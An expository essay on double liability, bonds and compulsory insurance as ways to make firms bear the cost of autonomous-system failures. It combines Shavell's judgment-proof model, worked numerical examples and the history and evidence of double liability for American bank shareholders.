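# Double liability, bonds and compulsory insurance as ways to make firms bear the cost of automation failures

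## How limited liability caps the cost of an automation failure

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they invested in a company. *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985) gives the example of someone who buys $100 of stock and has only $100 at risk. The company must still pay whatever a court orders, up to the value of its assets. If it owes more than that, the people it harmed don't receive the rest.

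Limited liability matters for automation because a firm that replaces workers with an automated system saves their wages every year, but if the system fails badly enough to bankrupt the firm, people outside it bear part of the loss. Governments can shift some of that loss back to the firm and its owners by making shareholders liable for more than their investment, as most American bank shareholders were before the 1930s, by requiring the firm to post a bond in advance, or by requiring it to carry liability insurance.

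The deployer of an autonomous system is the firm that puts it to use, and the developer is the firm that built it. If a hospital runs a triage program written by a software company, the hospital is the deployer and the software company is the developer. Human oversight means people with the information, time and authority to check, stop or reverse what the system does. A clerk who has four seconds to approve each decision does not have enough time to provide this oversight.

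Human oversight of automated systems tends to weaken over time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build, defend and test, describes how a person usually starts by approving each action ("in the loop"), then watches a stream of actions ("on the loop"), and finally reads a summary afterwards ("out of the loop"). People stop checking properly when a system is nearly always right, and when a machine can repair a flaw in seconds, an approval step becomes a bottleneck that somebody will remove. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that approving every action is only one form of oversight, and an extreme one. Audits, live monitoring and automatic cut-offs also leave people in control, and often cost less.

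### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when its assets are smaller than the harm it may have to pay for. Shavell (1986) analyzes the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat a $100,000 judgment exactly like a $30,000 one, since a court can collect only $30,000. Similarly, if an electricity company has $100 million in assets and an accident at its planned nuclear plant could cost billions, the company may build the plant when it shouldn't, because it can lose at most $100 million. It may also spend too little on safety.

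The argument needs very little algebra. Let x be what the injurer spends on care and p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, though by less with each further dollar. Let h be the harm and y the injurer's assets. The cost to everyone together is

x + p(x)·h

while the cost to the injurer is

x + p(x)·min(y, h)

where min(y, h) is whichever of the two is smaller. (The compact notation comes from Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, a later comparison of those two remedies. The 1986 article reaches the same result in a form that also allows for injurers who dislike risk.)

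When an injurer's assets, y, are less than the harm, h, it spends too little on care. If x is its spending on care, another dollar is worthwhile for society as long as it reduces the expected harm, p(x)·h, by more than a dollar. The injurer stops once another dollar no longer reduces its own expected liability, p(x)·y, by a dollar, which happens sooner because y is smaller. If its assets are a fifth of the harm, it values each dollar of expected harm prevented at twenty cents. It may also run an activity that it shouldn't, because it goes ahead whenever the benefit exceeds x + p(x)·y, although the benefit ought to exceed x + p(x)·h.

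All this assumes strict liability, under which the injurer pays whenever it causes harm, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if its care fell short of a standard. Shavell found the problem milder under negligence, because an injurer that meets the standard avoids liability entirely and so gains more from taking care. An injurer with few enough assets will still fall short of the standard.

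The effect of limited liability also depends on who is harmed. Customers who understand a risk will pay less for a risky product, so the firm bears some of the expected harm through lower prices, even if a court could never collect damages from it. Strangers don't buy the product, so the risk to them doesn't lower its price. Shavell therefore saw little case for asset or insurance requirements where a firm endangers only its own customers, though that conclusion depends heavily on what the customers know.

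AI companies fall on both sides of this line. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) treats AI legal services as a classic judgment-proof case: the providers are often early-stage companies with little money, and many of them also limit what they owe through their terms of service. Their victims are customers, but someone who turns to software because a lawyer costs too much is badly placed to judge its risks. For rich companies the cap matters only when the harm is enormous. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, makes that point about the largest AI developers, and adds that the prospect of a government rescue can cap a firm's losses too. (Trout works for a company called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.)

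### A firm with $20 million and a possible loss of $100 million

Suppose a firm with $20 million in assets and no debts deploys an autonomous system whose failure would do $100 million of harm to people who are not the firm's customers. Without human review, the chance of failure is 2% a year. Review costs $1 million a year and lowers the chance to 0.5%.

| Per year | Without review | With review |
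|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 2% | 0.5% |
| Cost of review | none | $1.0 million |
| Expected harm to everyone | $2.0 million | $0.5 million |
| Expected loss to the firm | $0.4 million | $0.1 million |
| Total cost to society | $2.0 million | $1.5 million |
| Total cost to the firm | $0.4 million | $1.1 million |

Review prevents $1.5 million of expected harm a year for $1 million, which is a good bargain. The firm sees only $0.3 million of that benefit, because it can lose $20 million and no more. So it drops review and is $0.7 million a year better off. Nobody has to be reckless or misinformed for this to happen; the managers may know all the numbers in the table. (Shavell treated care as effort, where here it is money, so a firm that pays for review has only $19 million left to lose. The correction is worth $5,000 a year.)

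What decides the matter is the firm's effective exposure, meaning the part of a possible loss that the decision-maker expects to bear, in advance or afterwards. The rule is to keep review if

fall in the probability of failure × effective exposure > cost of review

and the break-even exposure is therefore the cost of review divided by the fall in probability. Here that is $1 million ÷ 0.015, or about $67 million. The firm has $20 million at stake, so some $47 million has to come from somewhere before review pays for itself. It need not be the full $80 million that the victims would go without. Deterrence and compensation are separate aims, and in this example the first is cheaper.

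Changing these numbers moves the threshold a good deal. The firm would keep any review that costs less than $0.3 million a year, with or without the cap, and a review that costs more than $1.5 million a year would not be worth having. Limited liability distorts the decision only between those two figures. If the reviewers have started rubber-stamping and cut the chance of failure only to 1.5%, the break-even exposure rises to $200 million, twice the harm itself, and the firm would be right to drop them. Under a negligence rule that counted review as due care, a firm that kept it would owe nothing after a failure, and the break-even exposure would fall to $50 million, still two and a half times what this firm has.

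Limited liability also creates an activity problem, because a firm may profit from running a system that should not run. Suppose the system earns the firm $1 million a year before the costs of review and accidents. Even with review, it costs society $1.5 million a year, so it should not run. But because the firm's liability is capped, it expects to make $600,000 a year by running the system without review.

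A firm can also reduce the $20 million its owners stand to lose. *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) gives examples of companies limiting what injured people could collect from them. Tobacco and hazardous-waste companies put dangerous business into separate subsidiaries, and after the Exxon Valdez oil spill Shell announced plans to have independent contractors carry its crude oil. Borrowing also reduces what owners can lose, since secured lenders collect before accident victims do. If our firm owed $15 million to such a lender, its owners would have $5 million to lose, and review would be worth $75,000 a year to them. A company worth $500 million can limit its loss to about $20 million by putting the system in a subsidiary with that much in assets.

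Pollution offers one of the cleaner tests of whether firms respond to the cap. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court narrowed the circumstances in which a parent company must pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's toxic sites. Courts in some parts of the country had already taken the narrow view, so the ruling changed the law for only some plants. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared those plants with the rest. Where parents gained protection, their subsidiaries' toxic ground emissions rose by 5–9% over the next five years relative to the other group. Plants cut back on pollution-reducing changes to their production processes by 15–17%. The increase in emissions came mostly from the less solvent subsidiaries, consistent with Shavell's model. Output and employment did not measurably change.

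This evidence supports the claim about care but not the one about activity. It also concerns parent companies, which control their subsidiaries and can tell them what to install. Small, dispersed shareholders might respond differently.

### Failure as a filter

A hopeful reply is that firms that delegate too much will have accidents, lose money and disappear. Economists call this process selection. Firms with lower costs or higher profits grow and others shrink or close, whatever anyone intends. Narayanan and Kapoor expect selection to favour human control because they think poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. Their main example is self-driving cars, where Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, pulled ahead while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, fell behind.

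One accident led to Cruise's decline. In October 2023 a driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who landed beneath a Cruise robotaxi, and the robotaxi then dragged her 20 feet to the curb. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) reports that the victim received a settlement of roughly $10 million, California regulators fined the company for being less than truthful about the accident, and General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024. This shows that the filter can work, but the cap on liability never applied, because General Motors could easily pay the settlement. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves attribute much of the harm to Cruise to the loss of its licence.

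Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect the opposite in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that as AI systems come to make better and faster decisions, companies that insist on strict human oversight will fall behind companies that hand over control, and may become uncompetitive. The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Narayanan and Kapoor also say that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common across industries, and that they happened because companies could leave the costs to others. On both views, whether competition rewards oversight depends partly on how much of a failure's cost the failing firm pays.

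If a hundred firms like the one above operated without review and another hundred kept it, about 82 of the first group would have had no failure after ten years, compared with 95 of the second. Each of those 82 would also have saved $10 million, half its original assets, which it could spend on lower prices or growth.

An investor who owned the whole unreviewed group would save $100 million a year on review but lose about $30 million a year more to failures than the owner of the reviewed group. If owners bore the full harm, the extra losses would be $150 million a year, and the reviewed group would be the better investment. Bankruptcy removes a failed firm whether its accident causes $20 million or $2 billion in harm, so any harm beyond the firm's assets puts no extra pressure on anyone to be careful.

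### What the cap is for

Limited liability shelters careless firms, but Easterbrook and Fischel argue that it also makes capital cheaper, mainly by helping people invest in businesses they do not run. Shareholders who can lose only their stake need not watch the managers so closely, or check whether fellow shareholders are rich enough to pay their part of the firm's debts. Shares trade at a single price because the buyer's wealth does not affect what they are worth, which lets an outsider buy up a badly run company and replace its managers. Investors can also spread their savings over many firms, so managers can take on a risky but worthwhile project without threatening anyone with ruin.

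The example shows some of the drawbacks of removing the cap. A saver who owns 1% of the firm has $200,000 invested in it. If shareholders had to cover the $80 million shortfall in proportion to their holdings, a failure would cost that saver a further $800,000. Someone with the same stake in fifty such firms, none of them with review, could expect that bill about once a year. Diversifying, the usual way to reduce risk, would no longer protect the saver against ruin. Sensible people would demand much higher returns or refuse to invest, even in firms whose systems are worth having.

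Easterbrook and Fischel also think critics exaggerate the harm, because lenders and employees charge for the risk of not getting paid and firms have their own reasons to insure. This argument is persuasive for people who choose to deal with the firm, but much weaker for accident victims, who, as Easterbrook and Fischel concede, can hardly negotiate in advance. Hansmann and Kraakman focus on those victims. They suggest there may be no good reason to prefer limited liability over unlimited, proportionate liability when a company injures outsiders, though they admit the answer depends on facts that are hard to establish. Their rule would still cap a shareholder's liability at the point of personal bankruptcy.

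### Three ways to raise the exposure

Some measures raise a firm's exposure above the ordinary cap without removing the cap. They differ in who pays and when.

Under double liability, shareholders pay after the failure. They lose their investment, as they would under limited liability, and can also owe up to the par value of their shares (the face value the company assigned to them). In American banking, the receiver, the official who wound up a failed bank, collected this money through a demand called an assessment. Extended liability is the broader term for any rule that makes shareholders liable for more than their investment, whether double, triple or unlimited.

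With a bond, the firm commits the money before it starts. It can deposit cash or securities, which it gets back if nothing goes wrong. Or it can buy a surety bond, a third party's promise to pay if the firm fails to meet an obligation. If the surety pays, it has the right to recover the money from the firm.

Compulsory liability insurance requires anyone carrying on an activity to hold cover for harm to others. The firm pays a premium every year, whether or not a failure occurs, and the insurer pays the victims, ordinarily without recovering the money from the firm. Trout describes a risk-based premium, which rises and falls with the firm's expected losses, as in effect bringing those losses forward and spreading them over time. The law has to compel the purchase because much of the premium would pay for losses that the firm could otherwise leave to its victims. In Shavell's example of a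 person with $30,000, 70% of the price of full cover would pay for the $70,000 that no court could collect.

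## How double liability worked in American banks

By the 1830s most American states had limited what shareholders in ordinary companies could lose, but many made an exception for banks. Banks then printed their own paper money, and a banknote was only a promise to pay the holder in coin. When a bank failed, its depositors and anyone holding its notes could lose money.

Double liability took decades to become an established rule. *Double Liability at Early American Banks* (Bodenhorn, 2015) traces it to bank charters of the 1800s and 1810s. Pennsylvania adopted it in 1808 and dropped it two years later. Three New England states applied it only where managers had run the bank badly, but mismanagement was hard to prove and cases could take years in court. New York tried double liability in the 1820s and replaced it in 1829 with a state scheme that insured banknotes.

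New York's constitutional convention of 1846 brought back double liability for the state's banks, effective from 1850. Around the same time, many states passed free-banking laws, which let anyone who met standard conditions open a bank without a special act of the legislature. A free bank had to back its notes with bonds. The bonds protected noteholders but not depositors, so six states adopted double liability together with free banking to protect the banks' other creditors. By the early 1850s about half the states had the rule in some form.

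Congress copied New York when it created national banks during the Civil War. Section 12 of the act that the U.S. Congress passed in February 1863 made each shareholder liable for the par value of his shares "in addition to the amount invested in such shares". Tufts and Tufts (2021), in *Shareholder Double Liability and Depositor Losses in Failed National Banks*, date the clause to 1864, but they cite a Senate debate of 9 February 1863, and the printed statute confirms the earlier year. (Their history comes from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC, the federal agency that charters national banks.)

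Senator John Sherman of Ohio, who proposed the wording, told the Senate that a bank's creditors should have "something more than the stock to fall back upon". He thought twice the stock would make them safe "beyond all danger". He also said double liability would "prevent the stockholders and directors of a bank from engaging in hazardous operations" (quoted in Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021, *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*). Sherman therefore wanted both compensation and deterrence, but he didn't say which should take priority if they conflicted.

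He left the problem of collecting the money to future Congresses. The next U.S. Congress replaced the 1863 law with the *National Bank Act* of June 1864, which authorized the receiver of a failed bank to enforce the liability. To encourage the very largest state banks to join, the new act also let their shareholders keep ordinary limited liability if the bank already had $5 million of capital and a further surplus of 20%.

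State legislatures followed the federal example. The economic historian Richard Grossman counted fewer than ten states that required double liability in 1851, 18 in 1875 and 34 in 1930 (cited in Salter, Veetil and White, 2017, *Reducing Banks’ Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability*). Mitchener and Richardson (2013), in *Does “Skin in the Game” Reduce Risk Taking?*, count 38 in 1929, including states with stricter rules. Colorado and California had stricter rules, but including them accounts for at most two of the four extra states.

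In Colorado, which had triple liability, shareholders could owe twice the par value of their shares on top of their investment. California set no upper limit, but each shareholder owed only a proportionate part of the bank's unpaid debts, so rich shareholders did not have to pay what poor ones couldn't. Britain's version of unlimited liability was harsher because solvent shareholders also had to pay the bankrupt ones' portion.

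Double liability appealed to states partly because it cost them almost nothing to run. Aldunate and colleagues note that 39 states eventually adopted it, 32 of them before they had a banking department. Several more states joined after the banking panic of 1907. Idaho's supreme court struck the rule down in 1923.

### One $100 share in a failed bank

Suppose a national bank has $100,000 of capital, divided into 1,000 shares of $100 each. A shopkeeper owns one share, which she bought for $130. The bank stops paying its debts, and the comptroller of the currency appoints a receiver, who takes over the books and starts selling the assets. The comptroller advertises in newspapers for three months, asking anyone with a claim on the bank to come forward.

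Secured creditors and the costs of the receivership come first. Say the bank owes everyone else $700,000, and the receiver expects to have $640,000 for them. The shortfall is $60,000, or $60 a share, so he sends the shopkeeper an assessment for $60. She has already lost her $130. The most he can assess her is $100, the par value of her share, whatever she paid for it.

If a shareholder doesn't pay the assessment, the receiver can sue her. Delaying gains her little, because the courts let receivers charge interest from the date of the assessment. She doesn't have to cover the share of those who cannot pay, since the 1864 act made shareholders liable "equally and ratably, and not one for another".

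A few years later, the assets have fetched $25,000 less than expected, so the receiver makes a second assessment, of $25. The courts allowed repeated assessments because receiverships were slow, and depositors would otherwise have waited years for their first payment. The shopkeeper's $85 goes to the Treasury, and the comptroller divides it among the creditors in proportion to their claims. If the shortfall had been $150,000, she would have owed $100, the maximum, and the creditors would have lost at least $50,000 even if every shareholder had paid in full.

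### How courts dealt with evasion

Shareholders had good reason to try to avoid double liability, and they often challenged it in court. According to Mitchener and Richardson, the US Supreme Court upheld it in more than fifty rulings, and lower courts did so in hundreds more.

The simplest way to try to escape double liability was to sell the shares to someone who could not pay. A bank insider who saw trouble coming could "sell" to such a friend, on the understanding that the insider remained the real owner. Aldunate and colleagues report that anyone who sold after the bank had got into trouble stayed liable. Some states also held sellers liable for up to a year if the buyer turned out to be insolvent, even if the bank had been sound at the time of the sale. Shareholders could not escape liability by putting shares in a child's name either.

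According to Tufts and Tufts, courts generally held liable whoever the bank's records listed as the owner, even if that person had sold the shares months earlier, because depositors relied on those records to judge whether the shareholders could pay. The courts made an exception for a seller who had tried in good faith to report the sale but whose bank had neglected to record it.

Some shareholders also had deposits at the failed bank. Someone with a $100 share and a $100 deposit wanted to use the deposit to cancel the assessment and owe nothing, but the courts refused to allow this. The shareholder had to pay the assessment in full and then wait for repayment with the other depositors. If the bank eventually paid 63 cents on the dollar, a shareholder assessed at $100 would pay $100 and get back $63.

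A shareholder's liability continued after death. The 1864 act protected executors and trustees personally but made the estates and funds they held liable, and the Supreme Court upheld an assessment on a dead shareholder's heirs. The receiver had to claim alongside the estate's other unsecured creditors, so he might not collect the full assessment.

Holding companies posed a more serious threat to double liability, because a bank's owners could put its shares in a company with no other assets and let that company go bankrupt. The courts made the holding company's own shareholders liable for the assessment.

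Today, this ruling would stop a firm's owners from using an empty company to avoid liability, but it would not prevent the subsidiary strategy described earlier, in which a company worth $500 million puts its autonomous system in a subsidiary with $20 million. An assessment depends on the capital of the business that failed, so the parent could lose the $20 million and easily pay another $20 million, and its other $460 million would be safe.

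### What receivers collected

The OCC's final accounts, published in 1939, cover 2,973 receiverships. Receivers assessed shareholders for $181 million and collected $95 million, or 52%. Creditors had proved claims of $943 million and received $593 million, or 63 cents on the dollar. Shareholders supplied 16% of that money. Without their payments, creditors would have received about 53 cents on the dollar, ignoring the cost of collecting from shareholders.

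Unpaid assessments explain only part of the creditors' losses. Creditors were $350 million short, and receivers would have collected another $86 million if every shareholder had paid in full. Receivers had never assessed shareholders for the rest.

The averages hide a very wide spread. Tufts and Tufts looked separately at 2,537 failed national banks where the receiver made an assessment:

| Failed national banks, 1865–1935 | 10th percentile | 25th | Median | 75th | 90th |
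|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the assessment that the receiver collected | 17.8% | 32.8% | 52.0% | 71.1% | 85.3% |
| Assessments as a share of all the money the receiver raised | 3.4% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 16.0% | 27.6% |

At one bank in ten, the receiver collected less than 18 cents of each dollar he assessed, and at another one in ten he collected more than 85 cents. Receivers collected 85% of assessments in Delaware and 75% in Massachusetts, but only 25% in Nevada and 16% in the District of Columbia. They generally collected a smaller share west of the Mississippi, except in Utah and California.

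The amount a receiver could demand also varied, because it depended on the bank's capital. At failure, the median bank had capital equal to 13.5% of its assets, but a tenth of the banks had less than 6.2% and another tenth had more than 43.7%. Double liability added the least protection for creditors at thinly capitalized banks, where shareholders' money already protected them least.

Older histories give a lower total. *Double Liability of Bank Shareholders*, a 1992 article by the legal scholars Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller that revived interest in the subject, puts federal collections at $68.4 million for 1865 to 1934. Mitchener and Richardson repeat that figure. The most likely reason for the difference is that thousands of banks failed in the early 1930s and receiverships took years, so accounts published in 1939 would include payments that arrived after 1934.

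The two totals imply similar recovery rates. Macey and Miller found that receivers collected about 51% of what they assessed, against the OCC's 52%, and that collections equalled 28% of creditors' net losses. The OCC's $95 million comes to about 27% of creditors' losses. The OCC's figure of 16% is lower because it measures collections as a share of payments.

### Banks that closed before they failed

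The assessments may understate how much the rule helped depositors, because a bank that closed while it could still pay everyone never went into receivership. The OCC granted 14,394 national charters in its first 72 years. By 1937, 5,290 national banks were left, and 5,907 had gone into voluntary liquidation, 41% of all charters granted.

Some researchers, including Macey and Miller, attribute this to double liability. If a bank's assets have shrunk until they exactly equal its debts, the owners can close it now and get nothing, or take a gamble that is equally likely to gain or lose $50,000. Under limited liability they should gamble, since they keep the gain and the depositors bear the loss. If the owners would have to pay the $50,000 themselves, the gamble's expected value to them is zero, and they may as well close the bank while the depositors can still get all their money. Managers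 often owned much of the stock and knew the state of the books, so they could act in time.

An earlier version of the 2013 study, Mitchener and Richardson's *Skin in the Game?*, gives Macey and Miller's breakdown of bank closures by period. Of the national banks organized between 1863 and 1912, 22.8% liquidated voluntarily and a little under 5% failed permanently. Voluntary liquidations still outnumbered involuntary ones by nearly three to one from 1913 to 1928, when many rural banks were in distress, and slightly outnumbered them even from 1929 to 1933.

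These counts are suggestive but can't show what caused the closures. Nearly every national bank had double liability, so there is no comparison group of national banks without it. Owners also close banks for ordinary reasons, such as retirement or a good offer from a rival. Comparing the periods before and after repeal doesn't help much either because, as Salter and colleagues point out, fewer banks closed in any manner once the government insured deposits.

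The argument also applies only partly to automation. A bank usually loses its capital over months or years, which gives an attentive owner time to get out, but an autonomous system may do most of its harm in a single accident, before anyone knows there is a reason to stop.

### Repeal, 1933–1937

The Depression turned public opinion against the rule. More than a third of the commercial banks that existed in 1929 had disappeared by the end of the crisis, and receivers sent assessments to shareholders who were often in financial trouble. Many of them had played no part in running the bank. They had bought shares as ownership spread during the boom of the 1920s, or had inherited them from parents or grandparents. They saw an assessment as a fine for somebody else's mistakes, and their resentment grew into a political movement.

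Depositors, too, had lost faith in double liability, because a claim on a ruined shareholder was worth very little. It raises the least money in a general slump, when shareholders' other savings lose value along with the bank.

Double liability also made it harder to rescue the banks. They badly needed new capital, but investors hesitated to buy shares that could leave them owing money if a bank failed. Mitchener and Richardson add that the rule may have kept the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, the federal body set up to support banks and other businesses, from buying the banks' preferred stock.

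The 1933 law that created federal deposit insurance also removed double liability from national bank shares issued after 16 June of that year. In 1935 Congress allowed national banks to end the liability on their older shares too, from 1 July 1937, if they gave six months' notice. Most of the prominent ones ended it that day.

The states followed quickly because a bank that disliked its state's rules could switch to a federal charter. At least 15 states lifted the liability only for banks that joined the new deposit insurance scheme, and at least 12 required banks to build up more retained earnings first. Congress ended the remaining federal liability in 1953, and in 1956 Arizona became the last state to repeal its law.

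Deposit insurance removed much of the banks' interest in keeping double liability. The rule had helped sound banks attract deposits because shareholders would have to help cover depositors' losses if a bank failed, but insured depositors did not need this protection. Wilson and Kane's *The Demise of Double Liability as an Optimal Contract for Large-Bank Stockholders* (1996) offers a similar explanation, in which the rule lasted as long as it was a good bargain between shareholders and creditors. Macey and Miller thought that politics had prevailed over economics and that the country "took a wrong turn".

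Congress replaced double liability with a capital requirement as well as insurance. The comptroller had warned in 1934 that banks would need more capital of their own if their shareholders no longer had double liability. The 1935 law therefore made each national bank retain a tenth of its net earnings until its surplus equalled its common stock. This surplus gave creditors roughly the same extra protection as double liability, but the money was already in the bank and could absorb losses before the bank failed.

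### Double liability for the $20 million firm

The firm in the earlier example has $20 million in assets and could do $100 million of harm. It will pay $1 million a year for human review only if it has about $67 million at stake.

Suppose the firm's shareholders are subject to double liability, their shares have a total par value of $20 million, and a receiver would collect 52% of the assessment, as receivers did from bank shareholders. After a failure, the shareholders would lose their $20 million and pay another $10.4 million. This raises the firm's effective exposure to $30.4 million and the value of review to its owners from $300,000 to $456,000 a year. That would be enough to justify some cheaper forms of review, but this one costs more than twice as much. Even if every shareholder paid in full, the exposure would be $40 million and review would be worth $600,000 a year, which is still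 less than it costs.

California's rule would come much closer to making review worthwhile. Shareholders would owe their proportionate parts of the whole $80 million shortfall, and at a 52% collection rate they would pay $41.6 million. That would bring the exposure to $61.6 million and make review worth $924,000 a year, slightly less than it costs. The firm would keep review if receivers could collect a little over 58%. Receivers in Massachusetts collected a higher percentage than that from bank shareholders, but they never asked for more than the par value of the shares. Here they would be asking for four times as much, so the collection rate would presumably fall.

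Double liability suited losses that were smaller, relative to capital, than the firm's. At the median failed national bank, examiners classed assets equal to 82% of the bank's capital as worthless, so a second payment from shareholders, equal to that capital, could cover a good part of the damage. The firm's accident would cost five times its capital, so a second payment would cover at most a fifth of it.

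A modern version for autonomous systems would also have to cover strangers whom the systems injure. The 1864 act covered a bank's "contracts, debts, and engagements", and the people it protected had mostly chosen to deal with the bank. The modern rule would also need a new measure of what each shareholder owes, because many American companies now give their shares a par value of a cent or less. Even in the state banks of the 1920s, paid-in capital was only about half of total equity. If the same were true of this firm, double liability would raise its exposure to about $25 million, and review would be worth $378,000 a year.

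## Whether double liability made banks safer

Senator Sherman expected double liability to protect depositors and discourage reckless banking, but these aims can conflict. Owners who could lose more have a reason to lend carefully. But depositors who expect shareholders to cover some of their losses have less reason to monitor the bank, and they may lend it more money at lower interest. This can weaken what economists call market discipline, the pressure that depositors put on a bank by withdrawing money or demanding higher interest.

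*Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline* (Anderson, Barth and Choi, 2018) puts both effects into one model. (Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss.) In a made-up example of how the model works, a bank has $20 million of its owners' money and $80 million of deposits, and lends out all $100 million. The owners can make safe loans, or riskier ones that pay more when they succeed but add ten percentage points to the chance that the bank fails. If it fails, the loans are worth nothing. Double liability would then cost the owners another $20 million, so the riskier loans would cost them an extra $2 million on average (0.10 × $20 million). If the owners would otherwise expect to gain less than $2 million from the extra risk, double liability makes them prefer the safe loans.

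A depositor at the same bank can withdraw a dollar today, or leave it there and collect $1.10 next year if the bank survives. Under limited liability she gets nothing if the bank fails, so she should withdraw once she puts the chance of failure above 9.1%. Under double liability the shareholders' extra $20 million would pay depositors 25 cents on the dollar, and she can afford to stay until the chance reaches 11.8%. (If q is the chance of failure, she stays as long as 1.10(1 − q) + 0.25q is more than 1.)

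Under limited liability, depositors would therefore withdraw their money from a bank with a 10% chance of failing, but under double liability they would leave it there. The fear of losing deposits gives a bank a reason to lend safely, and double liability weakens that fear.

Which effect is larger depends on how much depositors know. In the model, they receive an imperfect warning about the bank's loans, and double liability makes them ignore warnings they would otherwise have acted on. If depositors never learn anything useful, they exert no discipline for double liability to weaken, so it can only make the owners more careful. If depositors are well informed, the lost discipline could outweigh the owners' extra caution.

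Double liability may also change how much a bank borrows. Aldunate and colleagues point out that owners might borrow less because failure would cost them more, or borrow more because depositors accept lower interest rates. If a bank's charter is valuable enough, its owners may avoid dangerous risks with or without double liability.

### Leverage, volatility and failure

Researchers have measured banks' risk in several ways, and some of their disagreements come from the choice of measure.

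Leverage is the ratio of a bank's assets to its owners' capital. A bank with five dollars of assets for every dollar of capital becomes insolvent if it loses more than a fifth of its assets. Leverage is easy to calculate from old published accounts, but it doesn't show whether the bank's loans were sound. Depositors could also see a bank's leverage and respond to it, so a bank that wanted to take more risk had reason to do so in ways they couldn't see.

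Volatility is how much the value of a bank's assets swings. Researchers estimate it from share prices, which can reflect what investors know or suspect about the bank's loans. They can only do this for banks with traded shares, so the samples are small and leave out ordinary country banks.

Bank failure is the outcome that regulators and depositors most want to avoid, and it can expose risks that never appeared in the accounts. But it is an imperfect measure of risk-taking, because careful banks can fail through bad luck or a panic, while a good economy can keep careless ones open for years. A study of failures therefore needs many banks, a convincing comparison group and a severe shock, which the Depression provided.

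### Neighbouring states in the Depression

In 1928 nine states still gave shareholders of their state-chartered banks ordinary limited liability. Aldunate and colleagues matched these states with neighbours that had double liability. They dropped states with too few banks or a history of state deposit insurance, leaving six states with limited liability (Alabama, Connecticut, Missouri, New Jersey, Tennessee and Virginia) and six with double liability (Georgia, Kentucky, Maryland, Massachusetts, New York and Pennsylvania). Some of these states lie in two Federal Reserve districts, so the comparison has eight pairs.

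Both sides of a pair had to be in the same Federal Reserve district, because the regional Reserve Banks followed very different policies during the crisis. Both sides also had to have similar failure rates among national banks. These banks had the same rules everywhere, so similar rates suggest that the Depression hit both places about equally hard.

The average state bank in the double-liability states was about four times the size of the average one in the limited-liability states, and small banks failed much more often in the Depression. The researchers therefore kept only banks that had a counterpart of similar size across the border, usually within 25%. That left 4,222 banks, which they followed from the end of 1928 to February 1933, just before President Roosevelt temporarily closed every bank in the country.

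A bank counted as distressed if it closed, another bank took it over, or it had to issue new shares to replace lost capital.

| State banks, end of 1928 to February 1933 | Double liability | Limited liability | Relative difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any distress | 28.6% | 37.0% | 29% more | 0.030 |
| Closed permanently | 15.5% | 18.6% | 20% more | 0.331 |
| Taken over | 8.5% | 14.4% | 69% more | 0.101 |
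| Closed temporarily | 3.3% | 2.4% | 27% fewer | 0.448 |
| Issued shares to replace lost capital | 2.1% | 2.8% | 33% more | 0.547 |
| Closed permanently or taken over | 24.0% | 33.0% | 38% more | 0.042 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the liability rule made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The gap in total distress meets that standard, but the gaps in permanent closures and takeovers do not when tested separately. Total distress is also the fairer comparison, because one state's regulator might have arranged a takeover where another would have closed the bank. Distress was more common under limited liability in all eight pairs, though the gap ranged from under 2 percentage points in one Tennessee–Kentucky pair to 15 points between Missouri and Kentucky.

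Much of the result depends on treating a takeover as a sign of trouble, although healthy banks merge too. The accounts support this treatment, because in 84% of the takeovers with surviving figures, the combined bank wrote off some of the two banks' paid-in capital. If all those losses came from the bank that disappeared, it had lost 65% of its paid-in capital on average. Double-liability shareholders also had a reason to look for a buyer, because a takeover could spare them an assessment. This would have produced more takeovers under double liability, but the study found fewer.

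### National banks as a second comparison

The Depression might have been worse in limited-liability states. Aldunate and colleagues checked this using national banks, whose shareholders had double liability in every state. If local conditions explained the gap between state banks in limited-liability and double-liability states, a similar gap should appear between national banks in those states.

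In a sample of 5,633 state and national banks, 35.8% of the state banks in limited-liability states got into trouble, compared with 28.5% in double-liability states, a gap of 7.3 points. Among national banks, the rate was 2.7 points lower in limited-liability states (21.0% against 23.7%). Relative to national banks, state banks therefore did 10 points worse in limited-liability states. This estimate is larger than the 7.3-point gap among state banks alone, but less certain (p = 0.105).

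The study also helps to separate the effect of incentives from that of capital. A bank with more capital can absorb more losses, so it will fail less often even if its managers behave as before. That makes it hard to learn from capital requirements whether owners with more at stake are more careful. Double liability adds nothing to a bank's funds until after it has failed. The two groups also had almost the same capital relative to assets in 1928, with liabilities averaging 81.5% of assets at the double-liability banks and 81.6% at the others, and their cash holdings were similar. If the comparison is fair, the gap in distress came from how people behaved.

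Aldunate and colleagues think the owners' behaviour explains the difference. Limited-liability banks may have made worse loans before 1929, or taken desperate risks once they began losing money. Nobody can tell which from the surviving accounts, some of which don't separate loans from securities.

Depositors might also have run on limited-liability banks sooner because they had less protection there. Official forms recorded why banks suspended, and loans that borrowers failed to repay on time explained most of the extra permanent closures. Heavy withdrawals contributed only about 30% as much. But the forms gave no causes for takeovers, which account for most of the gap in distress. The researchers argue that takeovers rarely followed runs, because runs moved too fast for a negotiated sale and often hit potential buyers too. This argument is plausible, but it is less direct evidence than a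 recorded cause.

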